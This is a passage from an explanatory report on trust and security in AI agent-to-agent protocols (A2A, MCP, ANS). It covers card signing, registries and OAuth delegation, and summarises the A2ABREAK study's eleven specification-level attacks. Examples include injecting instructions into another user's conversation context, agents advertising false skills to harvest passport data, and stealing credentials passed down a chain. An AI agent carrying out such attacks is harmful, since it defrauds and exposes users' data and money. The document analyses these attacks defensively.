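If the travel company's agent fetches the card from the hotel's own domain over an encrypted connection, the fraudster has to break into the hotel's website or its domain settings to replace the card. The copy is more useful to the fraudster when a client gets its cards from somewhere else, such as a directory, a stored file or another agent.

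Ordinary web certificates don't expose the copy. A2A requires encryption in production, and clients SHOULD check the server's certificate. But this check only confirms that the client has reached `hotel-mirante.example`, and the fraudster owns that domain and has a valid certificate for it. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The most common type of certificate proves that someone controls the domain, but not that the domain belongs to the supplier.

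### Signing the card

A signature lets a client detect changes to a card. Two programs can write the same card with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and either difference would break a signature, so the signer first puts the text into a standard (canonical) form. For Hotel Mirante, the procedure is:

1. Remove the `signatures` field, along with optional fields that the hotel never set.
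2. Sort the field names, write numbers and text in a uniform way, and delete unnecessary spaces. The rules for this come from an internet standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme.
3. Write a short header with the signing algorithm and an identifier for the key (`kid`). The header may also give the address of a file of public keys (`jku`).
4. Encode the header and the card, join them with a full stop, sign the result with the hotel's private key, and attach the signature to the card.

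The specification's worked example keeps an empty list of skills in the signed text because that field is required, but omits an empty list of extensions. A developer who treated the two alike would produce signatures that fail verification in every correct client.

The client repeats the first two steps on the card it received, then obtains the hotel's public key and checks the signature. This check fails if the fraudster leaves the hotel's signature on the edited card, because the address is part of the signed text.

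The fraudster could delete the signature instead. A2A makes signing optional ("MAY") and recommends, but doesn't require, that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card ("SHOULD"). A client that accepts unsigned cards will therefore accept the stripped copy. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to an open-source toolkit for building agents, describes signing and verification as separate options that developers must turn on. When verification is on, the client rejects every unsigned card from the servers it covers, because an attacker could otherwise remove the signature. That is the right rule, but it also shuts out honest agents whose owners never signed their cards.

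The fraudster's best option is to sign the copy with a new key, publish the matching public key on `hotel-mirante.example` and put that address in `jku`. A client that follows the link finds a key that fits, and verification succeeds. This shows only that the card's author controls the key the card points to, not who the author is.

The client therefore has to get the key, or at least a rule for accepting keys, from somewhere other than the card. It might keep a list of keys for companies it knows, or accept key files only from a domain it already associates with the hotel. AG2 leaves this to the developer, who writes the function that receives `kid` and `jku` and returns a key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* similarly says that operators need a policy on which signers to accept and what to do when someone revokes a key.

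A signature stays with the card, so a client can still check it after the card has passed through a directory or spent a month in storage, whereas an encrypted connection protects the card only while it travels between machines. The client can check the signature only if the directory passes on the whole card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version with five fields that don't include `signatures`, so a client that receives only this version has no signature to verify.

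Withdrawing a signature is harder than making one. A2A forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys, but its signing rules don't explain how a client would find out that a key had been revoked. The signature's header doesn't need a date either, so an old card that points to a server the hotel has since given up will keep passing the check for as long as clients accept the key that signed it. If someone steals the key, each client has to separately stop accepting it.

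### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent's identity to an internet domain and has an outside party verify the link. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed it as a directory of agents. The second version, by Courtney and colleagues, concentrates on identity and leaves directories to others. ANS joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November 2026 with eleven supporting organisations and a seven-document specification, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026).

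GoDaddy sells domain names, so it has a commercial interest in a system that gives every agent a domain name. Its staff hold three of the five seats on the first steering committee, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS. The committee must hold an election within twelve months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

In the April 2026 draft by Courtney and colleagues, which expired that October, Hotel Mirante would register its agent like this:

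1. The hotel sends a registration authority the agent's domain, version and address.
2. The authority sets a challenge that only the domain's controller can meet, such as adding a particular record to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book.
3. The hotel gets an identity certificate for that version of the agent, under a name such as `ans://v1.0.0.agent.hotelmirante.example`. It also needs an ordinary web certificate for the domain.
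4. The authority enters the registration in a public log, and the hotel publishes DNS records that point to the entry.

The log is built so that its operator can't rewrite it without being detected. The operator computes a short hash of each entry, then of each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single root hash, which it signs. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries, and the client uses them to recompute the root. Changing an old entry would change the root, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect it. According to the draft, this protection weakens if the registration authority and the log's operator collude, and one company may run both.

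Clients decide how much to check. At the level the draft calls Bronze, a client checks only the web certificate, as any browser does. Silver also compares that certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's signed DNS records, and Gold adds a check of the log. Servers can also use the identity certificate to check callers. An A2A server MUST check callers against the login methods it has declared, but a caller has to obtain its credentials separately beforehand, so an agent new to the server has none. If the maker of Ana's assistant had registered it, the assistant could present its identity certificate and the other agent would know which domain was calling.

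If thieves take over the hotel's agent, the hotel can ask the authority to revoke its registration. The authority records this in the log, and the draft's target is for the revoked certificate to appear in public status lists within five minutes. The authority also has to revoke a registration when it detects that the domain has changed hands. Some clients could still miss the news:

- A Bronze client never looks at the log.
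- A client may accept a stored receipt from the log without contacting it. The receipt proves that the agent registered, but not that its registration is still good.
- If the log is unreachable, clients fall back to the weaker checks, so an attacker who can block access to the log might be able to hide a revocation.

Someone also has to detect the break-in. ANS provides for monitors that compare an agent's published records with the log, but they won't detect a thief who leaves those records unchanged.

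The lookalike card is a more basic problem. The fraudster controls `hotel-mirante.example`, so he can meet the challenge, collect both certificates and pass the Gold checks. The draft's remedy is to link the registration to a legal organisation, for instance through a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies. This link is optional because the draft keeps the minimum for registration low by design. A small guesthouse may well not have such a code.

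Backers of ANS have also promised more than the draft provides. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans in June, it said ANS would let people verify an agent's permissions and whether its code had changed. Under the draft, the log proves only which version the operator declared, and when. If the hotel replaces the model behind its agent without registering a new version, its certificates stay valid. It's FOSS, writing after the November launch, describes ANS as covering only an agent's identity. Evidence about the running software would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps TRACE, a specification for hardware-backed records of what AI agents run. The Linux Foundation took on TRACE in August 2026.

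### Directories, registries and decentralised identifiers

ANS is one of several ways to check an agent against something outside its card. A related project, DNS-AID, is mainly for finding agents. With DNS-AID, domain owners publish each agent's address and protocol in signed DNS records and link those records to the server's certificate (Help Net Security, *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*, 2026). ANS uses the same format for its main records.

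AGNTCY is a set of open-source components that agents from different vendors can use to find, identify and message one another. Cisco released it in March 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) took it over that July. Its directory identifies each record by a hash of the contents, and publishers can sign their records. An agent can use the hash to detect any change to a record, but not to learn whether the publisher has since withdrawn it. The directory can now also check an agent's ANS identity, which gives it a source of revocation information.

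The MCP project opened a registry of public MCP servers in September 2025. To list a server, a publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or a domain, and the server's name must begin with that account or domain. This prevents a stranger from publishing under a payment company's name. The registry stores descriptions and links rather than the software, and it relies on package hosts and other catalogues to scan for malicious code.

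The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a smaller rival to A2A, uses decentralised identifiers, a web standard for names that point to a document containing public keys. In ANP, this document is stored on the agent owner's web domain. An agent signs its request with a private key, and the recipient fetches the document and uses the public key to check the signature. ANP needs no central registry, but it still depends on domains and web certificates, so an attacker can use a lookalike domain to impersonate an agent here too.

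| Scheme | Who vouches | For what | How a compromised agent loses its standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Holder of the signing key | The card's text is unaltered | Each client stops accepting the key |
| ANS | Registration authority | Control of a domain, and the version declared | The authority revokes the registration and logs it |
| AGNTCY directory | Publisher, and ANS where the agent has registered | The record's contents; control of a domain | The publisher withdraws the record, or ANS revokes the registration |
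| MCP registry | The registry's operators | The publisher's control of an account or domain | The operators or the publisher remove the listing; copies that users have installed keep running |
| ANP | Owner of the web domain | Which keys belong to the agent | The owner removes the key from the document |

With ANP and signed cards, only the owner can withdraw an identity at the source. That works if thieves have taken over an honest hotel's agent, but not if the hotel itself is dishonest. ANS and the MCP registry each have an outside party that could act against a dishonest owner if its rules allow it and someone brings it evidence.

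### What Ana's assistant can find out about the hotel

Ana's assistant normally has no contact with the hotel's agent and may not know it exists. So only the travel company can check the hotel, and the assistant can't tell whether the company did.

Suppose, though, that the travel company's agent passes on the hotel's card, and the hotel has signed it and registered with ANS. The assistant can establish who published the card, as long as it gets the key from the hotel's own domain. It can also establish which domain is behind the address. To connect that domain with a building in Lisbon, it needs something more, such as a Legal Entity Identifier or the web address on the confirmation of an earlier stay.

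Ana's agent still can't tell whether the hotel's agent can book a room. The card contains the hotel's own description, and neither the signature nor the registration is evidence that the description is true. Ana's agent also can't tell whether the hotel's agent will be honest. A hotel with valid certificates can charge Ana €540 for a room that it sells elsewhere for €400. A thief who has taken over the hotel's server holds its keys and will pass every check until somebody revokes those keys.

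If the hotel has neither signed its card nor registered, the assistant can establish only which domain it is dealing with.

### Evidence of skill and honesty

Courtney and colleagues leave competence and conduct to two layers outside ANS. One layer consists of statements from third parties, such as security audits, certificates of compliance with health-privacy law and lists of an agent's software components. The agent's owner links to them from an ANS file called a Trust Card. An auditor typically renews such a statement once a year, but the hotel may change its agent every week. Most of these documents also concern how carefully a company runs its systems, so Ana couldn't learn from even an excellent security audit whether the agent confuses twin rooms with doubles.

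The first version of ANS was more ambitious. *Agent Name Service (ANS) for Secure AI Agent Discovery v1.0*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, proposed checking agents' capabilities with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof needs a mathematically precise statement, such as "this program produced this output", and "this agent is good at finding hotels" is too vague. The April 2026 draft lists zero-knowledge proofs as future work, for the narrower purpose of showing that an agent is running the code its owner declared.

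An independent tester could provide clients with more direct evidence of the agent's skill by giving it a few hundred booking tasks and signing the results, together with the version tested. But the tester would have to repeat the work for each new version, and a dishonest owner could run a better agent during the tests. The draft leaves standard types of claim and the accreditation of claim issuers to future work.

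The other layer is reputation. Companies that the draft calls Trust Index providers would gather records of transactions, payments and disputes and use them to score each agent. The scores could change within seconds. They would attach to the domain, so an agent would keep its history when its owner updated the software. Clients could choose among competing providers.

The main objection is that an agent's owner can fake a good record. In "The Sybil Attack" (2002), John Douceur showed that one party can almost always pose as many unless a central authority certifies identities. With agents, a fraudster could easily run a hundred fake travellers that book rooms at his fake hotel and praise it. A scoring company might count only bookings with a real payment, but he would be paying himself and would lose only the card fees. At 2%, a hundred fake stays at €540 each would cost him €1,080, which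 he could recover by defrauding two or three real guests. Competing scores wouldn't help much if they all used the same fake bookings.

People already buy reputations this way. In "The Market for Fake Reviews" (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied sellers who bought Amazon reviews through private Facebook groups. The sellers' ratings and sales rose at first. After they stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews grew. Honest customers eventually corrected the record, but a fake hotel would need good ratings for only a few weeks to defraud people.

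An accurate record can also mislead. Fu and colleagues describe "rug-pull" attacks, in which an agent turns malicious after others have come to rely on it. Someone might build a good score over a year of small bookings and then cheat on many large ones at once. Someone might also buy a lapsed domain for its history, which is one reason ANS has to revoke registrations when a domain changes hands. An agent with a ruined score can start again under a new domain for a few euros. Clients can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this also hurts honest newcomers, a problem Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001).

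Reputation is more reliable when the reports come from parties that are hard to fake. A card company, for example, knows how often a hotel's guests dispute their charges. But relying on such companies would give a few of them great influence over which agents get work. Infoblox, which wrote the first code for DNS-AID, and GoDaddy oppose relying on any single vendor's private scores, according to Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS*. They want trust decisions to rest on open signals that anyone can verify cryptographically. Such signals exist for an agent's identity, but nobody has yet found one for its honesty.

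## What can go wrong when every agent obeys the A2A specification?

A dishonest agent can do a good deal of harm without breaking any of A2A's rules. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks on version 1.0 by an adversary who logs in properly, sends only valid messages and follows every MUST and SHOULD. They assumed that all optional safeguards were on, including signed Agent Cards. The adversary can be a client, a remote agent, or an agent in the middle of a chain, acting as both.

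Developers can prevent some attacks by including an optional signature. But if an attack works even when everyone follows all of the specification's recommendations, the gap is in the specification, and every correct implementation will have it unless its developers add their own protection.

### From 929 statements to eleven findings

The A2A specification is a long document in ordinary English, and the rule that blocks an attack may be many pages away from the passage that seems to allow it. The researchers, from Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, used language models to turn the text into something they could search step by step:

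1. One pass over the text collects definitions, such as the possible states of a task. A separate pass collects the sentences that contain words like MUST, SHOULD and MAY. After merging the two lists and checking each entry against the source, the researchers had 929 statements.
2. Only 283 of these describe a state or a change of state. From them the researchers built a state machine, a map of the conditions an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to the next. The final version has 37 states and 76 transitions. One transition, for example, takes a task from "working" to "auth-required" when the agent needs a credential.
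3. A model searches the map for suspicious places, such as a step that exposes data without a check on the caller.
4. A second step tries to refute each candidate. It replays the attack through the map and searches the specification for any rule that would prevent it. Three of the authors then review the survivors by hand.

A candidate counts as a vulnerability only if it has three parts, written (π, ρ, φ) in the paper: a path π through the state machine that a fully compliant party can follow, a security goal ρ that the specification states and the path violates, and a missing rule or mechanism φ that would have stopped the attack.

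Five search runs produced 17 different candidates, of which the automated check accepted 16. Reviewers confirmed 11 of those, set one aside as a duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 accepted candidates were real, a precision of 73.3%, so human review was essential even after the automated check. However, the reviewers were judging their own system's output and spent about 15 minutes or less on each finding.

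Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, but it depends on a recall figure that nobody can verify. F1 combines precision P with recall R, the share of all real flaws that a method finds, as 2PR/(P + R). With P at 73.3%, F1 is 84.6% only if R is 100%, and nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws to check that against. When the researchers ran their method on 14 older protocols with known state machines, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, so it may well have missed some of A2A's flaws too.

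For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, which did the hardest steps in their own system, the specification without the state machine and asked it for attacks under the same conditions. Two runs produced nine candidates, and none passed the checks, mostly because they relied on steps that the specification already forbids. The researchers conclude that a model needs an explicit map to track which rules apply at each step. That is plausible, but they compared two of these runs with five of their own system, and they tried only one model, which newer ones have since surpassed. The price may be the more useful result, since a full run cost about $41 in model fees and A2A's maintainers could afford to repeat the analysis for every new version.

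The eleven findings fall into four of the six stages into which the researchers divide an exchange. They found none in authentication or termination. The paper describes three findings in detail and gives the other eight a name, a type of threat and references to the specification, so the table explains those eight from the sections cited:

| Stage | Finding | Gap in the specification | Possible harm |
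|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | Nobody checks the skills that an agent advertises | Leaked or false data |
| Discovery | Key trust gap | A signed card can itself point to the key that verifies it | Leaked data |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | Conversation contexts have no owner | Leaked or false data |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | A stream of updates can outlast the client's right to see them | Leaked data |
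| Task execution | Artifact chunk integrity | Results can arrive in pieces, with no checksum to expose a missing or altered one | False data |
| Task execution | Concurrent access | A task can change between an agent's check and its next action | Leaked or false data |
| Task execution | Unverified webhook address | A client can direct updates to a web address without proving that it controls it | Leaked data, outages |
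| Interruption | Authorization scope amplification | No rule limits the authority an agent requests mid-task to what the task needs | Leaked or false data |
| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | The original user's identity doesn't travel down the chain | Leaked data |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents can end up waiting for each other | Outages |
| Interruption | No timeout | A paused task can wait forever | Outages |

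### Conversations without an owner

When Ana's assistant first contacts the travel company's agent, the agent can create a context, an identifier that groups the tasks and messages of one conversation. Agents may keep a history under this identifier, so Ana can later ask for the same hotel as last time.

Suppose a stranger who also has an account at the travel company obtains Ana's context identifier. His client sends a message with that identifier and no task identifier, which is the normal way to start a new task in an existing conversation. The agent must reject a message whose context and task don't match, but this message has no task to compare. The agent opens a new task and answers with access to Ana's history, so its reply may reveal her dates, her budget or what she has approved. The stranger's message also becomes part of that history. If he writes that the customer will now pay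 up to €900, the agent may act on this the next time Ana's assistant contacts it.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the agent record who created each context and refuse access to anyone else unless the creator has agreed to share it. With that permission, two coworkers could still plan a trip in one conversation.

Whether A2A lacks such a rule is less clear than the paper suggests. The researchers read the specification's authorization requirements as covering only tasks, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* applies them to "tasks and other resources" and requires a check on every request. A context containing Ana's history is arguably such a resource. However, each agent defines its own authorization model, so a travel company could give every customer access to every context and still claim to comply.

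The project's developers lean towards that second reading. In March 2026, months before the paper, the GitHub user amit-raut reported the same problem in A2A's Python kit and submitted a fix with an optional ownership check. An attacker would need a valid identifier, which amit-raut expected to leak through logs or through a second flaw in the same report. A reviewer replied that A2A doesn't require a context to belong to one user and leaves that decision entirely to the agent's developer. Another project member explained that the kit stores nothing by context, and that an agent that does can look up who is calling. He had still fixed "a few bad patterns" in the project's sample code. Other developers have probably made the same mistake, since even the official samples needed fixing.

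### A request that seems to come from Ana's own assistant

A2A establishes identity separately for each connection. The hotel's agent can verify that the travel company is calling, but no standard field tells it that the work is for Ana. This starts to matter when the hotel's agent needs something from her, such as access to her account with a loyalty scheme:

1. The hotel's agent pauses its task as auth-required.
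2. The travel company's agent can't provide the access, so it pauses its own task in the same way.
3. Ana's assistant sees the pause and passes the request to Ana.
4. Ana sees a request from her own assistant and goes to the loyalty scheme to approve it.

Each pause normally comes with an explanation, but this is free text, so the travel company's agent can write anything in it. Ana can't verify which agent made the request or how many agents are in between. The loyalty scheme can't either, since A2A gives it no record of the chain. A malicious agent in the middle could also keep any credential that passes through it and reuse it later.

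The specification offers some protection against theft. It recommends sending credentials outside A2A, directly to the agent that needs them. If they have to pass through the chain, they should work only for the agent that made the request. Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody can bind a credential to an agent that the protocol never identifies. The objection is good, but theft still depends on the credential passing through the wrong agent. Uninformed approval is the more general problem because it arises even when the credential goes directly to the right one.

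Under the proposed fix, each authorization request would have to carry a signed record of the user and every agent in the chain, and credentials would work only for the intended agent.

### Skills that nobody checks

The skills on an Agent Card are the owner's claims, so a rogue agent can list false ones to attract other agents. Suppose one advertises help with visa applications. Ana's assistant finds the card, picks the agent for that skill, logs in and sends her passport details. The agent keeps the details and returns an invented confirmation, which other agents may then rely on. No error appears because every message is valid under the specification.

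Lotfi and colleagues propose letting an independent body sign a statement that covers an agent's skill, identity and key, and how long the statement is valid. Before delegating a sensitive task, the client would have to verify the statement with a key from its own list of trusted bodies, never with one the agent's card supplies. The researchers accept that the statement doesn't guarantee what the agent will do once it has the task.

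Another difficulty is that an A2A message has no field for the skill the caller wants, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. The remote agent infers the skill from the text. Ana's assistant could therefore check a statement about visa applications and still have no standard way to tie its request to that skill.

It is debatable whether this finding shows a flaw in A2A. The web's protocols don't check that a shop can deliver what it advertises either, and people rely on reviews, card companies and courts instead. But a person usually looks at the shop before handing over a passport number, whereas an assistant may choose an agent and send the data within a second.

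### What the formal models showed

The researchers built small mathematical models of these three attacks. They modeled the attacks involving contexts and skills in Alloy, a tool that searches all possible arrangements of a limited number of objects for one that breaks a stated rule. They modeled lost identity in TLA+, a language for describing how a system changes over time, and used its checker to explore the possible sequences of events.

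Each model included A2A's existing protections but still produced a counterexample, such as a client inside a context that belongs to someone else. When the researchers added their repair, the rule held. This is decent evidence that the repairs stop the attacks as described. The argument about "other resources" remains unsettled, because the researchers had to decide what A2A already requires before they could model it. They haven't formally verified repairs for the other eight findings or assessed whether any of the repairs would work with existing software.

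### Can Ana call off the trip?

Suppose a friend in Lisbon offers Ana a spare room, and she tells her assistant to cancel. The assistant sends `CancelTask` to the travel company's agent, which must check that the assistant has the right to cancel this task. The agent then tries to cancel it and returns the task's new state, or an error if it is too late. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed, and its cancellation rules set no deadline.

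Some of this is unavoidable, since no protocol can unsend an email or make a hotel refund a payment. But A2A could require the agent to list what it had already done, and it doesn't. A "canceled" task may leave behind a reserved room, a €540 charge, both or neither. The assistant also has only the agent's own report that the work has stopped. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for cancelling A2A tasks on one of its services, tells clients to expect no more updates "if supported". Ana's assistant couldn't distinguish an agent that has stopped from one that carries on silently.

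Ana's assistant reaches the hotel's agent only through the travel company's agent. *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, a guide from the integration software maker MuleSoft, says that each agent that passes on work creates its own task and context identifiers for the requests it receives. These identifiers apply only between two agents. Ana's assistant has no identifier for the hotel's task, so it can't cancel that task itself. The travel company's agent would have to send its own `CancelTask`, which A2A's cancellation rules don't require. Ana might therefore see "canceled" while the hotel's agent goes on to charge her card.

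If the connection drops before the assistant receives a reply to its first message, it has no task identifier to use in a cancellation. Version 1.0 added a `ListTasks` request for finding such tasks. Ghumare notes that before this, a client that lost its identifiers had lost the work. If the assistant sends its message again, Ana could end up with two bookings, because agents MAY detect duplicates but don't have to. Sending a cancellation twice is safe, although the second attempt may return "task not found" if the agent has already deleted the task. Agents return the same error for a task that never existed or that the caller isn't allowed to see, so it is weak evidence that the cancellation worked.

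### Streams, loops and endless waits

The travel company may also want to revoke a client's access. Its agent must authenticate every incoming request, but a stream of updates is a single request followed by many replies. If the company revokes access while a stream is open, no new request triggers a check, and the updates can continue until the task ends. Short-lived tokens don't help if the agent checks the token only when the stream opens.

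Updates that the agent sends to a web address have a similar weakness, because the specification requires the agent to keep the address until the task is complete or somebody explicitly deletes it. Whenever an agent revokes a client's access, it could also close the client's streams and delete the client's addresses. A2A seems to allow this but does not require it.

Circular delegation can also leave agents deadlocked, even without an attacker. The travel company's agent asks the hotel's agent for a room. The hotel's agent requires a payment guarantee, so it opens a task with the travel company's agent, which won't guarantee payment until it has a confirmed room. Each now waits for the other, and because every hop has its own identifiers, neither can easily tell that both tasks belong to the same trip. Internet packets carry a counter that every router reduces by one until the packet expires,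 which stops them from looping forever, but A2A has no such counter for delegated tasks.

A2A sets no time limit for a task that has paused for input or authorization. An attacker could open thousands of tasks, let them pause and never answer. Agents SHOULD limit how many requests they accept, and they can fail or reject a stale task at any time, so a careful developer can contain the damage. But the client has no standard way to learn how long a paused task will stay open.

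An agent can also resume an old task when the user approves it late. When an agent receives a credential outside A2A, it MAY resume work immediately, without waiting for another message from the client. Suppose the hotel's agent pauses for Ana's approval, she doesn't notice, and her assistant books another hotel. Three weeks later she finds the request in her inbox and approves it. The first booking can then go ahead, and if her assistant has stopped listening for updates, it won't find out. Her assistant should have cancelled the first task, but a deadline on the request would have protected her even if it didn't.

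### How far the findings reach

Lotfi and colleagues analysed the text of the specification and didn't attack any running agent. They say that building a test environment to reproduce the attacks is future work. Developers can close several of the eleven gaps themselves, and the Python kit for version 1.0 already tracks who owns each task, so a deployed agent won't necessarily have all eleven. Deployed agents can also have faults that this method can't detect, because it assumes that every agent follows the specification. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more practical approach, using six concrete attacks to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems that use A2A.

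Some of the findings also matter much more than others. Most experienced developers would add a time limit even if the specification didn't require one. The problem of the user's identity is harder, because one careful developer can't fix it alone. A record of the chain is useful only if every agent passes it on in a form the others can verify, so it has to be part of a shared standard.

The researchers sent A2A's maintainers their proposed repairs and the context and identity findings, which they consider the most severe. According to the paper, the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but the paper doesn't describe the committee's position. If the committee gives every context an owner, it will reverse the answer the project's reviewer gave in March.

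The working draft of the specification had changed on a related point by August 2026, before the paper appeared. Under a section AGNTCY quotes, agents MUST NOT treat the auth-required state by itself as permission for anything, and they can't assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages in the same task. This should prevent some of the overreach in the finding on authorization scope. But the draft explicitly leaves the scope, validity and revocation of an approval to the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension. If Ana approves a €540 charge, A2A itself still has no rule for when her approval expires or how she can withdraw it.

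## What happens to a user's authority when agents delegate to other agents?

Ana's stay would cost less if the hotel's agent could spend her loyalty points. Her assistant can use her loyalty account because she logged in and approved the access, but the hotel's agent, two hops further on, can't. For it to spend her points, somebody has to pass on part of Ana's authority, and the loyalty scheme has to decide whether to honour a request from an agent it may never have dealt with.

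### Acting as Ana or acting for her

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for one party to use another's rights. In impersonation, the agent gets a token that names only Ana, so the loyalty scheme can't tell the agent's requests from hers. In delegation, the token names both Ana and the agent using her rights. An agent can also act purely on its own authority, as the hotel's agent does when it charges Ana's card with the hotel's token.

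| How the hotel's agent acts | Whom the token names | What the scheme's log shows if 20,000 points disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Ana | Ana spent them |
| Delegation | Ana and the hotel's agent | The hotel's agent spent them on Ana's behalf |
| Own authority | The hotel's agent | The hotel's agent spent them, with no sign of whether Ana agreed |

Impersonation is convenient because existing services work without changes, and the token can still be narrow in scope and short-lived. But Ana would struggle to dispute the missing points. Delegation also lets the scheme set different rules for agents. For example, it might let Ana, but not an agent, give points to a friend. Delegation seems clearly better when the agent belongs to another company, although every service then has to handle the second name.

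### Two separate checks

The hotel's agent can verify that the travel company is calling, but Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A doesn't carry Ana's identity down the chain. The travel company's agent may have misread her message, or Ana may not exist. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes the general case as a chain A₀ → A₁ → A₂. A₂ can authenticate A₁, but the authority for the request came from A₀.

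Evidence that a user authorized an action doesn't identify who is requesting it. Suppose Ana's assistant signs a statement that she will pay up to €600 for two nights in Lisbon. Anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a request, and the signature will still be valid because it covers only the statement, not the sender.

The hotel's agent therefore has to check who the caller is, whether the authority is genuine, and whether it was given to that caller. Otherwise a dishonest agent could log in under its own name and present a genuine approval that Ana gave to someone else.

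A2A doesn't specify whose identity a login establishes. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* allows the authenticated identity to represent an end user, a client application or both. One hotel might treat a login as the travel company's, while another treats it as Ana's.

### Exchanging one token for another

Token Exchange, an IETF standard from 2020, lets a program trade a token it has received for a new one that works at the next service. Suppose for now that every company in Ana's chain trusts the same authorization server:

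1. The hotel's agent receives a request with a token that names Ana and the travel company's agent.
2. It sends this token to the authorization server, together with a token that identifies the hotel's agent itself. It also names the loyalty scheme as the target and lists the scope it wants.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the hotel's agent may act for Ana. A token can name in advance a party that may do so.
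4. If the answer is yes, the server issues a new token for the loyalty scheme.

If the hotel's agent sends only the first token and nothing to identify itself as the acting party, it is asking to impersonate Ana. With both, the new token might look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Ana | The person whose authority is in use |
| `act` | The hotel's agent | The party now acting for her |
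| `act` inside `act` | The travel company's agent | The party that acted before |
| `aud` | The loyalty scheme | The only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `points:spend` | What the token permits |

The nested `act` fields can record a delegation chain of any length, which would help investigators after a fraud. They are less useful for preventing one, because the standard requires a service to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, with earlier actors listed only for information. Even if the loyalty scheme distrusts the travel company, which acted earlier in the chain, it has to judge this request by the current actor, the hotel's agent.

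The exchange also doesn't link the new token to the old one. If Ana withdraws her assistant's access, agents further down the chain can keep using the tokens they already have until those expire, unless the companies have built their own way to pass on the withdrawal. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and a token in one of the standard's examples lasts one minute.

### When each company has its own authorization server

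The assistant's maker, the travel company, the hotel and the loyalty scheme would probably each rely on a different authorization server. The loyalty scheme's server would then need rules for which of the others to trust and a way to verify their tokens. It would have to match the travel company's "Ana" to a member number, and a permission such as "book travel" to one of its own. It would also need a policy on whether an unfamiliar hotel's agent may act for a member.

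Jones and colleagues deliberately leave these matters out, and the standard places no requirements on the trust model. *AAuth-Protocol* (IETF, 2026), a draft proposal for authorizing agents, has the same need. When an agent calls a service in a different trust domain, the two domains' authorization servers have to federate, which means agreeing to rely on each other's statements. Four companies could need six such agreements. Shared protocols were meant to end this pairwise work, and they largely have for message formats, but companies still have to do it for trust.

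Companies that trust each other may still record the chain of delegation differently. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) writes that existing standards lack a consistent way to describe an acting party across different kinds of token. His draft would have each token separately identify the registered application, the person who gave the authority and the party using it.

In a related draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that Token Exchange has no interoperable rules for extending a chain, disclosing it or checking it over several exchanges. They define six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the chain. A travel company might use one of these to avoid showing a loyalty scheme its list of suppliers. Both documents are proposals, and companies can't yet rely on other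 companies' servers to follow them.

### Where MCP and A2A stop

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids token passthrough, so a server needs a separate token for each service it calls. MCP's security rules don't explain how that token should carry the user's authority. The core authorization rules draw on ten standards, but not Token Exchange. The July 2026 revision didn't address the problem either, as none of the six refinements described in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) concerns passing authority onward. MCP's optional extension for employers uses a token exchange at the employer's identity provider, but only to give an employee's application access to the first server.

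In November 2025, peteski22 looked at the official MCP servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe and found that each took a fixed credential at startup (*mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*). Every request from that copy of the server then reaches the service behind it under the same identity, whoever made the request. peteski22 considers this a rational workaround for developers, because MCP bans the easy method and no standard provides another. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), the MCP project's repository has an open request for explicit support for exchanging tokens on a user's behalf.

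Dissanayaka (2026) argues in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that MCP's approach prevents authority from leaking along a delegation chain by stopping it at each server. This is a good defence against theft, but it also stops legitimate authority at each server.

An A2A Agent Card can list five OAuth login procedures, two of them deprecated, and Token Exchange isn't among them. A client can still use Token Exchange to get its token, since A2A makes clients responsible for obtaining credentials. But A2A doesn't specify that the hotel's agent should expect two names in a token, or how it should handle them.

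### Tying a token to a key

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. If the hotel's agent sent such a token to the loyalty scheme through the travel company's agent, the travel company could copy it and spend Ana's points itself. Restricting the token's audience doesn't prevent this, because the travel company would be using the token at the service it was issued for.

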